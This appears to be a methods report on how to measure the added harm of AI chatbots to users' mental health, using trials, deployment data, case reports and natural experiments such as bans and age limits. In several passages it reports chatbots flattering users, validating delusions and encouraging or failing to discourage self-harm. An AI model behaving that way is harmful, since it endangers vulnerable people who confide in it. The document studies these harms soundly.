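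### People who choose a chatbot and people who are given one

Marginal harm concerns people who chose the chatbot, and they may respond to it differently from people randomly assigned to it. To test this, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked participants to recall a recent emotional experience and choose whether to discuss it with a person or an AI. They then randomly assigned participants to one or the other, regardless of their choice. Each participant had a five-minute text conversation with either another participant or a chatbot, both instructed to be supportive and empathetic.

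The researchers analysed ratings from 944 people across two experiments, one using GPT-4o and the other Claude Opus 4.6. Only people who had chosen the AI rated its support above a human listener's. The baseline is a stranger who is ready to listen immediately. Many people have no such listener late at night, but a close friend offers more. Ratings also measure harm imperfectly, because people may enjoy a conversation that confirms a damaging belief.

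A trial can overstate the harm to a chatbot's actual users if it includes people who would not choose the chatbot. Suppose the chatbot adds 1.2 cases per 10,000 among the million people who use it by choice, as in the original example, but would add 6 per 10,000 among people who prefer something else. A trial that recruited equal numbers of each would estimate 3.6 per 10,000, three times the harm to actual users. That estimate would help a health service planning to send all its patients to the chatbot. To estimate the harm to present users, the evaluator needs to recruit people who already want the chatbot, or ask all participants for their preference first, as Shi, Fang and colleagues did.

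If a study recruits people who want the chatbot, the controls will know they didn't get it. They may rate a human listener poorly out of disappointment, or open a chatbot on their phones.

Using a chatbot can also change what people would choose later. In both experiments, people who talked to the AI became more willing to choose it again, even if they had originally wanted a person. In a further study with OpenAI, 981 people talked to an AI daily for 28 days. Their preferences moved towards AI and away from people, but only when the conversations were personal. The mix of substitutes may therefore change as people use chatbots, and a five-minute trial can't measure the effects of a habit that forms over months.

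### When the control group uses AI too

Trials of what AI adds to human abilities usually compare it with ordinary tools. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, quotes a definition in which these "human uplift" studies compare a model with "status quo tools", such as internet search. But Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) point out that by the end of 2023, the two search engines with more than 90% of the market both offered free search based on language models. A participant in the control group who only searches the web may therefore still read an answer that a language model wrote.

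If those AI answers carry the same risk as the chatbot, they shrink the difference between the groups. Suppose 30% of the controls in the invented example rely on them. The control group's risk would then be 0.7 × 10.8 + 0.3 × 12 = 11.16 per 10,000, and the apparent effect of the chatbot would fall from 1.2 to 0.84 per 10,000.

This is an error if the evaluator's baseline is a world without AI, but not if it is a world that has lost only one chatbot, where people would still see those answers. Hong and colleagues wanted a world without AI, and could enforce it because participants worked on supplied laptops in supervised sessions. Even so, 4 of the 76 controls reported using AI occasionally, though excluding them changed none of the conclusions. A trial that people take part in at home could not block AI as thoroughly. For tests with a human comparison group, McCaslin and colleagues ask developers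 to report whom they recruited and how they obtained the group's results. A trial report also needs to state which AI features the controls could use.

The tested models also go out of date. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024 and published in February 2026. Three months later, *CARE-Bench* was using answers from ChatGPT-5.5. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests, but they say it is unclear whether real users would benefit. The older models could already name a relevant condition in almost every case, so they had the most room to improve at drawing out people's symptoms and giving clear advice. Repeating the same trial with a newer model, as Shi, Fang and colleagues did, partly solves this. The new trial also needs a new control group, because the substitutes will have changed.

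### The effect of what the chatbot says

Random assignment can measure the effect of giving people a chatbot without showing which parts of the conversation caused it. *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (Fresh and Shin, 2026) gives the example of a 40-year-old therapist and a 22-year-old internet troll who are randomly assigned to the same rude chatbot. The therapist calms the conversation down, while the troll replies with an insult and the exchange gets worse. The conversations differ partly because of the users' own personalities.

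Fresh and Shin write a conversation as a sequence:

*C = (A₀, R₁, A₁, R₂, A₂, ...)*

Each A is a message from the chatbot and each R is a reply from the person. Every message can depend on all the earlier ones, so the chatbot's messages partly reflect who the person is. Suppose that, within a trial's chatbot group, people who received flattering messages ended up worse off than people who didn't. The flattery may have hurt them, or people who were already in trouble may have steered the chatbot towards it. The second possibility is confounding, which can occur within the chatbot group even though people were assigned to that group at random.

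The most striking result of the Replika trial is that people who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported that it had a greater effect on their relationships. These people also tended to have a stronger desire for connection at the start. Guingrich and Graziano suggest that the chatbot influences people's social lives because they see it as humanlike. But the trial did not randomly assign people to see it that way, so their desire for connection, or something else about them, could explain both how they saw the chatbot and the effect they reported.

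An evaluator who wants to know the effect of flattery can randomise the rules the chatbot follows, which Fresh and Shin call its policy. Half of the users might get the normal version, and half a version with instructions to challenge false beliefs. The difference in outcomes would be the effect of those instructions, but not of any particular message. A developer deciding whether to add a safeguard needs this kind of trial. Randomising access is enough to measure the chatbot's total marginal harm.

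### How many people a trial needs

These trials measured knowledge, choices, ratings and loneliness, because serious harm is too rare to count in a group of ordinary size. The usual formula for the number of people needed in each group is

*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²*

Here p₁ and p₂ are the risks in the two groups. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, meaning that a trial of two equally risky options would wrongly show a difference one time in twenty. The 0.84 sets the trial's power, the chance of detecting the difference if it is real, at 80%.

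In the invented example, the chatbot's risk is 12 per 10,000 and the risk under the substitute mix is 10.8 per 10,000, so p₁ = 0.0012 and p₂ = 0.00108. The part in square brackets is about 0.002277, and the squared difference is 0.0000000144. Dividing the first by the second and multiplying by 7.84 gives about 1.24 million people per group. The evaluator would expect roughly 1,490 cases among the chatbot users and 1,340 among the controls.

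| Comparison (invented numbers) | Risk per 10,000 with the chatbot | Risk per 10,000 in the control group | People needed in each group |
| :--- | :---: | :---: | :---: |
| Each person's own substitute | 12 | 10.8 | 1,240,000 |
| The same, with 30% of controls relying on AI answers | 12 | 11.16 | 2,570,000 |
| Search for every control | 12 | 10 | 431,000 |
| Nothing for every control | 12 | 6 | 39,000 |
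| Each person's own substitute, among people at ten times the risk | 120 | 108 | 123,000 |

Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of people needed, and AI answers in search results narrow the difference enough to more than double the size of the trial. Comparing the chatbot with nothing takes far fewer people, but it is the wrong baseline for most of these users. Recruiting people at high risk also greatly reduces the number needed. The result would then apply to them, and the trial would need careful supervision because it would assign vulnerable people to options that might hurt them.

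In a trial the size of Bean and colleagues', the expected total is one or two cases of harm. A large chatbot company could randomly assign millions of accounts to two versions of its product. But it would have trouble finding out which users later came to harm, and its control group would be using another version of the chatbot, not a search engine or a forum.

### From intermediate outcomes to harm

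Researchers avoid needing such large trials by measuring a more common mistake that can lead to harm, such as choosing too little medical care. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 24% of people with the chatbot make this mistake, against 21.6% of people with their own substitutes, and that 0.5% of those who make it come to harm and nobody else does. The risks are then 0.24 × 0.005 = 12 per 10,000 and 0.216 × 0.005 = 10.8 per 10,000, as before. A trial that counts the mistakes needs about 4,800 people per group, instead of the 1.24 million needed to count the harms.

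The saving comes from assuming that a mistake is equally dangerous in both groups. If people without the chatbot were slower to correct their mistakes, so that 0.6% of mistakes led to harm, their risk would be 0.216 × 0.006 = 12.96 per 10,000. The chatbot would then prevent 96 cases of harm per million users despite causing more mistakes, and a trial that counted only mistakes, however precisely, would wrongly suggest that it added harm.

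Evidence for the link therefore has to come from elsewhere. Hospital records might show how often people with certain symptoms are harmed after delaying care, but those patients may differ from chatbot users. The chatbot could also affect harm in another way. It might help someone choose the right level of care and then, in a later conversation, reassure her that she can wait.

In two of the trials, the groups differed on one outcome but not detectably on another that was closer to the harm. Bean and colleagues' controls were better at naming conditions but not detectably better at choosing care, so an evaluator who measured only the naming would have expected a larger effect on people's health than the choices suggest. In the biology trial, the models helped people get further through the steps but did not lead to more completions, although there were too few completions to be sure that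 the progress made no difference. Outcomes closer to the harm are usually a better guide, but they also usually occur less often.

Loneliness scores over two weeks are an even less direct measure of serious harm. Loneliness matters in itself, but the scores can't show whether a chatbot makes a suicide attempt more or less likely. The average score can also improve while a few people get much worse. If a trial gives a chatbot to 600 people and none of them comes to serious harm, the 95% upper limit on the risk is about 3 ÷ 600, or 50 per 10,000, which is four times the chatbot's risk in the invented example.

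## What deployment data can and cannot show

Trials are usually too small to count serious harm, but AI companies hold records of hundreds of millions of people using chatbots. Deployment data include these records, user surveys, medical notes and incident reports. They cover real needs over months or years, which a short trial can't. Their main weakness is that people chose whether to use the chatbot, so the data rarely show what would have happened to the same people without it.

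### What OpenAI's figure counts

The best-known figures of this kind come from OpenAI. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that around 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Platformer calculated that, with more than 800 million weekly users, these rates amount to 1.2 million and 560,000 people respectively.

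These figures count people in distress who use ChatGPT. They don't show how many were in distress because of it, or what happened to them afterwards. Many had presumably felt suicidal before they opened the chatbot. In the invented example, the comparable number is the million people who bring a need to the chatbot, not the 1,200 who come to harm.

The share could even move in the opposite direction from harm. More suicidal people might confide in ChatGPT if it became better at helping them, and the 0.15% would then rise. The share would fall, without those people being any safer, if ChatGPT responded so coldly that they stopped confiding in it.

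OpenAI also has to detect these conversations, and it warns that small differences in measurement matter a lot when something is so rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 in 10,000 users have a suicidal conversation in a given week. A detection system catches 8 of them and wrongly flags 7 of the other 9,990. The company would report 0.15%, when the true share is 0.10% and almost half of the flagged users are mislabelled. If the system then became twice as likely to flag someone wrongly, the reported share would rise to 0.22% even if the users' behavior stayed the same. OpenAI cautions that its later measurements may not be comparable with its earlier ones.

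Detection systems can also miss harm that isn't visible in any single message. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes users who sleep badly, withdraw from other people and chat compulsively, even though neither side writes anything overtly unsafe.

Researchers have nevertheless used the 0.15% figure to estimate how often chatbots respond badly. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that Americans had about 4 million chatbot conversations about suicide or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. It estimates that the chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, in 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. By this estimate, bad responses rose in number but fell from 60% of such conversations to a third.

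The direction of the trend is more believable than the totals. Mengesha and colleagues based the rate of bad responses on OpenAI's tests, which were deliberately filled with conversations likely to go wrong. They also assumed that users of other chatbots behave like ChatGPT's. A bad response also does not necessarily cause an injury. Mengesha and colleagues say that a full analysis would have to subtract the harm that AI prevents by displacing other causes.

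### People who were already in trouble

Usage records cover only people who use the chatbot. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) compares relying on these records to studying the effects of smoking with data only on people who buy cigarettes. An evaluator needs a comparison group of people who didn't use the chatbot, which can be hard to find. Someone who has never opened a chatbot may still read a news feed arranged by an algorithm or have a doctor who uses AI. Parikh and colleagues call this ambient exposure, as opposed to the personal exposure of using a chatbot oneself. One person's use may also change what others see.

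Non-users aren't a fair comparison group if people turn to a chatbot because of the problem under study. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication. Hospital patients, for example, are more likely to die this week than other people, largely because they were ill when they arrived.

Suppose the source of help has no effect on risk. Distressed people have a risk of 100 per 10,000 whether they use a chatbot or a search engine, and everyone else has a risk of 5 per 10,000. If 10% of the chatbot's users are distressed, compared with 4% of searchers, the overall risk is 14.5 per 10,000 among chatbot users and 8.8 among searchers. Comparing the two groups directly would wrongly attribute the difference of 5.7 per 10,000 to the chatbot.

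| Invented numbers, with no effect from either tool | Chatbot users | Searchers |
| :--- | :---: | :---: |
| Share who are distressed | 10% | 4% |
| Cases per 10,000 users among distressed people | 10 | 4 |
| Cases per 10,000 users among everyone else | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| All cases per 10,000 users | 14.5 | 8.8 |

The chatbot adds no cases, although it appears to have a relative risk of 1.65 (14.5 ÷ 8.8) and to add 570 cases per million users. An evaluator who compared distressed chatbot users only with distressed searchers would find the same risk in both groups.

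That solution requires knowing who is distressed. Suppose a questionnaire identifies only 70% of distressed people in each group and never mislabels anyone else. When the evaluator compares people with the same questionnaire result, the chatbot still appears to add about 176 cases per million, because its users include more of the distressed people the questionnaire missed. That is more than the 120 cases the chatbot in the original example really adds.

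Confounding can also hide harm. If only 1% of chatbot users were distressed, because most wanted help with homework or spreadsheets, the relative risk would appear to be 0.68, and a chatbot with no effect would look protective. Such a mix of users is plausible. According to OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026), nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, building skills or productivity in a single week. A comparison of all teenage users with non-users would mostly reflect these uses.

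Reverse causation, a related problem in which the supposed outcome leads to the use, makes surveys taken at a single point in time hard to interpret. In *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues surveyed 1,805 Americans aged 18 to 49 in October 2025 and found that 35% used AI for mental health support at least once in a typical week. People with moderate to severe symptoms of depression or anxiety had 1.71 times the odds of doing so. People who had thought about suicide in the past year had 2.42 times the odds (95% confidence interval 1.49 to 3.95) of being among the 99 heaviest users, who regularly spent hours discussing their mental health with AI.

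The survey asked about suicidal thoughts over a year and AI use in a typical week, so the thoughts may have come first. Ueda and colleagues analysed suicidal thoughts as a predictor of AI use, not as a result of it. The survey therefore doesn't support a headline claiming that heavy chatbot use more than doubles the risk of suicidal thoughts.

They also asked 511 AI users who had seen a mental health professional whether their visits had changed since they started using AI for support, and 28% said they now went less often. If the chatbot replaced care these people needed, this could be an important source of harm. But some may have recovered or lost their insurance, and the survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

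### How cases come to light

Reports of individual cases can reveal a danger that nobody had thought to measure. They are much less useful for estimating how common that danger is, because each way of collecting cases over-represents a different kind of case.

*Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use*, one of the more systematic collections of cases, searched Danish psychiatric notes for "chatbot" or "ChatGPT". It identified 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have had harmful consequences, most often by worsening their delusions. The records covered nearly 54,000 patients, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. That is about 7 in 10,000, but it isn't a rate of harm, because staff did not routinely ask patients about chatbots and probably missed cases. The notes also can't show that the 38 patients would have been better off without a chatbot,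 as the researchers acknowledged. The same search found 32 patients who used chatbots in seemingly constructive ways, for example to understand their illness or for company.

These cautions can disappear when a finding enters an incident database. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), an entry in a monitor that collects news about AI, states that chatbot use "directly led" to worse mental health and suicides.

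*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports sent to the Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots. Users wrote 95 of them, and relatives, partners and others wrote the rest. Clinicians judged that 102 reports described delusions, and that the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs in 50 of those. More than half of the 185 reports mentioned social isolation, and four described a death by suicide.

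Everyone who wrote to the group did so because they believed a chatbot had done harm, so the collection contains nobody whom a chatbot helped through a crisis. The clinicians' initial judgments of whether delusions were present matched in only 71% of the reports. The most important piece of background, whether the user had an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, is also unreliable. Among reports by users, 55% mentioned such a diagnosis, compared with 9% of reports by others, whose form didn't ask about it. An evaluator who read only the reports by others would conclude that chatbots mostly harm people who were previously well.

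Deaths are overrepresented in news reports. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Hudon, 2026) reviewed 71 articles about 36 cases. Suicide was the outcome in 57% of the articles with complete information on severity, compared with 2% of the reports to the support group. Only one of 61 articles drew on police or medical documents, and most relied on chat logs or screenshots. Lawsuits are an even more selective sample, because a family has to discover the conversations, find a lawyer and believe it can win. They also leave out cases in which a chatbot talked someone out of suicide.

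Doctors writing a detailed medical report can at least consider other causes. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a patient whose doctors thought the chatbot was one of several factors that affected the patient's behaviour, treatment and decline, but not the main cause of the psychosis.

Incident counts are also hard to compare over time, because they depend on how many people use chatbots and how readily journalists report on them, as well as on how dangerous chatbots are. When Mengesha and colleagues searched one public database for cases of chatbots encouraging or failing to discourage self-harm, they counted 2 for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Nearly all of the increase came from two entries that each described large numbers of people or chatbot characters, and one of these was a statistic about suicidal users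 that OpenAI itself had published.

For Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander tried to avoid this selection by surveying 4,156 readers who did not know the subject before they began. He asked whether they, their family, their co-workers or their 100 closest friends had shown signs of psychosis linked to AI. If each reader knew 150 such people, the survey covered 623,400 people, and readers reported 77 cases among them, or about 1 in 8,000. To test the method, Alexander also asked how many of these people had an identical twin or were called Michael, and the answers came close to the known rates.

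He rounded the result to 1 in 10,000 people a year. But of the 60 people whose cases were described clearly enough, 19 had been psychotic before they used AI, another 19 had major risk factors, such as drug use, and 16 had only picked up some odd ideas. The other six had no known risk factors and became fully psychotic, so he put the rate under a strict definition at 1 in 100,000.

Alexander's survey is much better than a collection of volunteered reports for judging how common these cases are, but it doesn't estimate marginal harm. Some of the people with risk factors might have become psychotic that year anyway, perhaps partly because of an internet forum. The strict definition has the opposite problem, because it excludes anyone who was already vulnerable, and a chatbot can make a vulnerable person worse. The surveyed readers may also not know about a friend's breakdown, or that a chatbot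 was involved.

Alexander's estimate of 1 in 10,000 a year need not conflict with OpenAI's 7 in 10,000 in a single week, because they count different groups. OpenAI counts every user who shows possible signs of psychosis or mania, including people who have been ill for years, while Alexander counts people whose psychosis an acquaintance connected to AI.

### A product that changes during the study

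A chatbot can change considerably while researchers are collecting data. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that the 15 August 2025 version of the model behind ChatGPT scored 0.273 on difficult conversations about mental health, and the 3 October version scored 0.926. A study that followed users from July to December would have averaged the effects of these two very different versions.

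The reports that Morrin and colleagues analysed may show the effects of earlier changes to ChatGPT. Where people gave a date, the harm had mostly begun between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made one of its models excessively flattering, and it also let ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. But the dates could also fall in this period because the number of users was growing, and because people were most likely to remember recent events when the support group began collecting reports in August.

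Parikh and colleagues add that a chatbot adapts its answers to each user. A result for "daily use" is therefore an average over many kinds of conversation, and it may not apply to the chatbot's next version.

### Two studies of AI and depression

Two papers by the psychiatrist Roy Perlis and mostly the same team show how much study design can matter. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 20,847 people in April and May 2025. The survey measured depression with the PHQ-9, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, on which 10 or more suggests at least moderate depression. People who used AI every day scored 1.08 points higher than people who never used it (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.62), and those who used it several times a day scored 0.86 points higher (0.35 to 1.37). Daily users had 1.29 times the odds of at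 least moderate depression.

The researchers adjusted for age, gender, education, income, race and where people lived. Also adjusting for social media use made little difference. They did not adjust for earlier psychiatric diagnoses. They say their results fit equally well with AI making people depressed, depressed people using more AI, or neither.

*Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) examined how often people used AI at the start and how their depressive symptoms changed afterwards, using surveys from June 2024 to January 2025 that questioned some people more than once. People who used AI several times a week or more ended up 0.18 points lower on the PHQ-9 than people who used it less or not at all, with a confidence interval from 0.94 points lower to 0.59 points higher.

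The most likely explanation for the different results is that many of the daily users in the single survey were already more depressed for other reasons. HMP Global Learning Network's *US Study Finds No Link Between AI Use and Depression* quotes the researchers as saying that the earlier findings "may have arisen from confounding". Chance alone probably doesn't explain a gap of about one point between estimates this precise. But the studies also looked at different levels of use, daily in one and several times a week in the other, and the surveys were up to a year apart, during which both chatbots and their users changed. Only 3,109 of the 19,099 people in the second study (16%) returned for the follow-up. The study could have missed an effect if people who became depressed were less likely to return, especially among frequent AI users.

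The second result is good evidence against a large average effect on depressive symptoms, but very weak evidence about rare, serious harm. Suppose 2% of frequent users became 20 points worse and nobody else changed. The average would rise by only 0.4 points, well within the confidence interval, even though 200 in every 10,000 frequent users had become severely depressed. The researchers looked for groups with different effects and found none. But if frequent users were as common among the participants who returned as they were at the start, there were only about 470 of them, and 2% would be nine people. At the invented chatbot's risk of 12 per 10,000, the study would be unlikely to include even one case.

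Neither study chose its comparison group to match what AI users would otherwise have done. *Association Between Social Media Use and Self-reported Symptoms of Depression* (Perlis, Green and colleagues, 2021) found that people with few symptoms who used Snapchat, Facebook or TikTok were more likely to report increased symptoms later. If that link is causal, an hour with a chatbot could be better for someone when it replaces an hour on TikTok than when it replaces an hour of sleep.

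### Imitating a trial

The second of the two AI studies used target trial emulation, in which researchers describe the randomised trial they would like to run and then imitate each part of it as closely as they can with existing data. *Diet quality and depressive symptoms in older adults* applied this method to records of older Australians. The researchers specified who could enter the imaginary trial, which diets they would assign, what outcome they would measure and how they would analyse it, then applied the same rules to the records. To check for reverse causation, they repeated the analysis without people who already had depressive symptoms or took antidepressants at the start.

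Writing the protocol forces researchers to decide when each person's follow-up begins and prevents them from using later events to assign people to groups. Whether the groups are comparable still depends on choosing a suitable comparison group and measuring how the groups differ.

Parikh and colleagues outline a study of teenagers with no earlier diagnosis of depression. It would measure their chatbot use for a year through questionnaires and phone records, and count how many become depressed. They point out that depressed teenagers may seek out chatbots, and that researchers would need to separate the chatbot's effect from the effect of whatever it replaced.

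An active-comparator design helps with both problems. Drug researchers often compare new users of one drug with new users of another drug for the same illness, because people who take no drug may not be ill. Chatbot researchers can likewise compare people who start using a chatbot for a particular need with people who start using a search engine or forum for the same need. In the invented case with no effect, restricting both groups to distressed people lowers the relative risk from 1.65 to 1.

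Including only new users also keeps a study from missing early harm. Suppose a chatbot harms 50 in 10,000 users in their first month and 5 in 10,000 in each later month, and the people harmed in the first month stop using it. A study of people who have already used it for a year would miss the first month, when the risk is highest.

Chatbot users who would otherwise have done nothing are harder to match, because the people they would be compared with never start using anything. Researchers could find people with the same symptoms who sought no help, but some of them will have thought their problem was minor and others that nothing could help. An active-comparator study therefore works best when it compares the chatbot with one substitute at a time.

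### One study in full

The following is an invented protocol for users who would otherwise have used a search engine. It would test whether adults with depressive symptoms are more likely to come to serious harm if they take the problem to a chatbot than to a search engine. It would need a country with national health records, and volunteers who agree to fill in a monthly questionnaire and share records from their phones and computers.

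| Part of the protocol | The trial researchers would like to run | How the study would imitate it |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Who takes part | Adults who score 10 or more on the PHQ-9, want help online, and have not sought help for their mental health from a chatbot or search engine in the past year | The same people, identified from the monthly questionnaires and device records |
| Options | Take the problem to one named chatbot, or to a search engine without using a chatbot for it | Whichever of the two each person first uses for the problem |
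| Assignment | By lottery | By choice, with statistical weights to make the searchers resemble the chatbot users |
| Start of follow-up | The day of the lottery | The day of first use, in both groups |
| Length of follow-up | Six months | Six months, whatever people use later |
| Main outcome | Suicide, hospital treatment for self-harm or admission to a psychiatric ward | The same, from national records |
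| Other outcomes | PHQ-9 score, recovery and visits to a professional | The same, from questionnaires and national records |
| Comparison | Difference in risk among people who want the chatbot | The same, after weighting |

The weights would use information from before the first day of use, including age, sex, income, education, past diagnoses, past self-harm, medication, alcohol, sleep, the latest PHQ-9 score and the number of people someone can confide in. The researchers would also compare people only with others who started in the same month, and record the chatbot version used and whether the search engine showed AI answers. Otherwise, the effect of a new model or search feature could be mistaken for a difference between the groups.

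Counting recoveries and visits to professionals is as important as counting injuries, because a chatbot might leave hospital admissions unchanged while helping many people recover sooner, or while discouraging them from seeing a doctor. One advantage of hospital records is that the people writing them don't need to know which group a patient is in.

The study would have to be large even though everyone in it is at high risk. If 100 in 10,000 searchers and 120 in 10,000 chatbot users came to serious harm, the usual sample-size formula gives about 43,000 people per group, and weighting would raise that number. If a monthly questionnaire reveals that someone is suicidal, the researchers are also ethically obliged to offer help, and that help may prevent some of the harm they are trying to count.

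### Looking for confounding that remains

Even this study might miss a factor such as a recent divorce, which makes people both more likely to open a chatbot at night and more likely to harm themselves. A negative control, which is a comparison where the chatbot can't have had any effect, can reveal the problem because any difference must come from something else.

One suitable outcome would be emergency psychiatric visits in the month before people first used either tool, which the researchers would leave out of the weights. Suppose that in the invented case with no effect, 50 in 10,000 distressed people had made such a visit in that month, compared with 2.5 in 10,000 other people. The future chatbot users would have had 1.65 times the searchers' rate, the same ratio as for the later harm. Since nobody in either group had used the chatbot yet, the researchers would know that the groups differed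 from the start.

Researchers can also look at a use that should be harmless. *Beyond Frequency*, a survey of Chinese university students, found no link between how often they used AI and their depressive symptoms. Using it for company was linked to slightly more symptoms, but so was using it for writing or for programming, and those links were a little stronger. Debugging code with AI seems unlikely to make students more depressed than treating it as a companion, so the workload or the kind of student may explain the programming result. Something similar could explain the result for companionship.

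If the negative controls show no difference, the researchers can still ask how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain their result. Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced a simple measure of this in 2017, called the E-value. For a relative risk (RR) above 1, it is

*E-value = RR + √[ RR × (RR − 1) ]*

The E-value is the minimum strength that a confounder would need in its links with both chatbot use and harm to account for the whole result. For a relative risk of 1.65, it is about 2.7, so a trait that was 2.7 times as common among chatbot users and multiplied the risk of harm by 2.7 could produce the result by itself. If one link is stronger, the other can be weaker. In the invented case, distress is only 2.5 times as common among chatbot users, but it multiplies the risk by 20, which is more than enough.

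The original example has a relative risk of only 1.11, which gives an E-value of about 1.5. Many ordinary differences between people are that strong, so an observational study could estimate the relative risk correctly and still be unconvincing. The odds ratio of 1.29 in the survey by Perlis and colleagues also gives an E-value of about 1.5, after an adjustment for how common depression is. A history of depression, which the survey did not measure, could easily have an effect of that size.

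A high E-value doesn't rule out errors other than confounding. Ueda and colleagues found an odds ratio of 2.42 for suicidal thoughts and heavy AI use. Its E-value is about 4.3, so it would take an unusually strong confounder to explain the association. But the association could also arise without a confounder if the suicidal thoughts came first and led people to the chatbot.

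## What happens to harm when access is withdrawn or changed

People sometimes stop using a chatbot for reasons unrelated to how they feel, such as an outage, a government block or a higher minimum age set by the company. Because these users didn't choose to stop, comparing harm before and after such an event avoids much of the confounding in deployment data.

Researchers can also measure marginal harm directly when a chatbot is withdrawn. People turn to their real substitutes, as they would in a trial whose control group can use anything except a chatbot, so any change in the number of people harmed already includes harm from those substitutes. If the invented chatbot from the first section disappeared for all of its million users, a researcher with good health records could detect the drop of 120 cases.

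### Outages, bans and staged releases

Outages affect all users at once, whatever their state of mind, but they usually last only hours, and many people wait for service to return. National bans last longer. Italy's data protection authority forced ChatGPT offline there for about four weeks in spring 2023, and *Beyond Code* (2025) used the ban to study software development. Some users may have kept access through a virtual private network, which makes a computer appear to be in another country. Counting them among the people who lost ChatGPT makes the effect of losing it look smaller than it was.

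Character.AI, a service where people chat with AI characters, announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November, according to Fortune (2025). It first limited young users' daily hours and gave them lists of other forums and mental health resources, as KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* reports. That may have made losing access easier for them, but it leaves researchers without a single date on which access ended. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) also describes the service's age checks as weak and easy to evade with a false age, so some users under 18 may have kept access.

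New York City and Los Angeles announced bans on students' use of generative AI in September 2026. New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools, so its high schools could serve as a comparison group. But schools can't stop children from using chatbots at home, so the bans may do little to reduce private conversations late at night.

A staged release instead gives some people access before others. The petition website Change.org gave its AI writing tool to users in the United States, Britain and Canada eleven weeks before users in Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) used the delay to measure the tool's effects. New laws can also start at different times in different places. New York's rules for companion chatbots took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026, according to *We Need to Know More About How AI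 is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026). These laws require disclosures and safeguards, so studying them would measure the effects of those requirements, not the effects of having no chatbot.

People still have a chatbot after a model update, so comparing harm before and after the update shows how one version differs from another. Morrin and colleagues call for studies that follow users over time and relate harms to particular releases. Most bans and age limits remove only one product, so their effects show how much harm that product adds while its rivals remain available.

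### Comparing changes in two groups

Harm can rise or fall after a withdrawal for unrelated reasons, such as exams or a recession. The method called difference-in-differences subtracts the change in a comparison group that kept its access:

*effect of the withdrawal = change in harm in the affected group − change in harm in the comparison group*

In an invented example, a new age rule covers a million 16- and 17-year-olds. The share who use a chatbot falls from 40% to 10%, and the number who come to harm in a year falls from 50 to 47 per 10,000. Among a million 18- and 19-year-olds, whom the rule doesn't cover, harm stays at 52 per 10,000. The rule's effect is then (47 − 50) − (52 − 52) = −3 per 10,000, or 300 fewer cases a year.

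The two groups can have different risks, but they need to have parallel trends, meaning that harm would have changed by the same amount in both without the rule. If harm among the older group had risen to 53, the estimate would be 4 fewer cases per 10,000, because researchers would assume that the younger group's risk would have risen by the same amount. Researchers can check whether the trends were parallel in earlier years, but can't prove that they would have stayed parallel.

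When access changes, nothing else that affects harm should happen to only one group. *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (2026) studied how changes in the supply of OpenAI's models affected online reviews, and used only the seven days on either side of each change to exclude other events. Seven days may be enough to see a difference in reviews, but depression can take much longer to develop or lift. A study of harm therefore needs a longer window, which is more likely to include other events.

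People may also react before they lose access. Character.AI gave about four weeks' notice, so some teenagers could have left early and others could have spent more time saying goodbye to their characters. If researchers treat those weeks as normal use, their baseline will be wrong.

### From losing access to stopping use

The 300 fewer cases are an average over a million teenagers, most of whom had never used the chatbot. Only 300,000 stopped because of the rule. If it affected harm only by making them stop, their average effect is

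*effect among those who stopped = fall in harm ÷ fall in the share using the chatbot = 3 ÷ (0.40 − 0.10) = 10 per 10,000*

This is an instrumental variable estimate in which the instrument is the age rule, which changes how many people use the chatbot. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) uses the same method in an experiment that randomly gave some of Alibaba's customer service agents access to an AI assistant. Not everyone with access used it, so the researchers used the random assignment as the instrument to estimate the effect on agents who used the assistant more because they had access.

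The estimate depends on four assumptions. The instrument must change use. It must also be unrelated to other causes of harm. Random assignment ensures this, and here the assumption of parallel trends can replace it. The instrument must affect harm only by changing use. News of the age rule might break this assumption by prompting parents to ask their children how they are. If those conversations prevented 100 of the 300 cases, the effect of stopping would be 6.7 per 10,000 instead of 10. The rule must also not lead anyone to start using the chatbot, perhaps because it is now forbidden.

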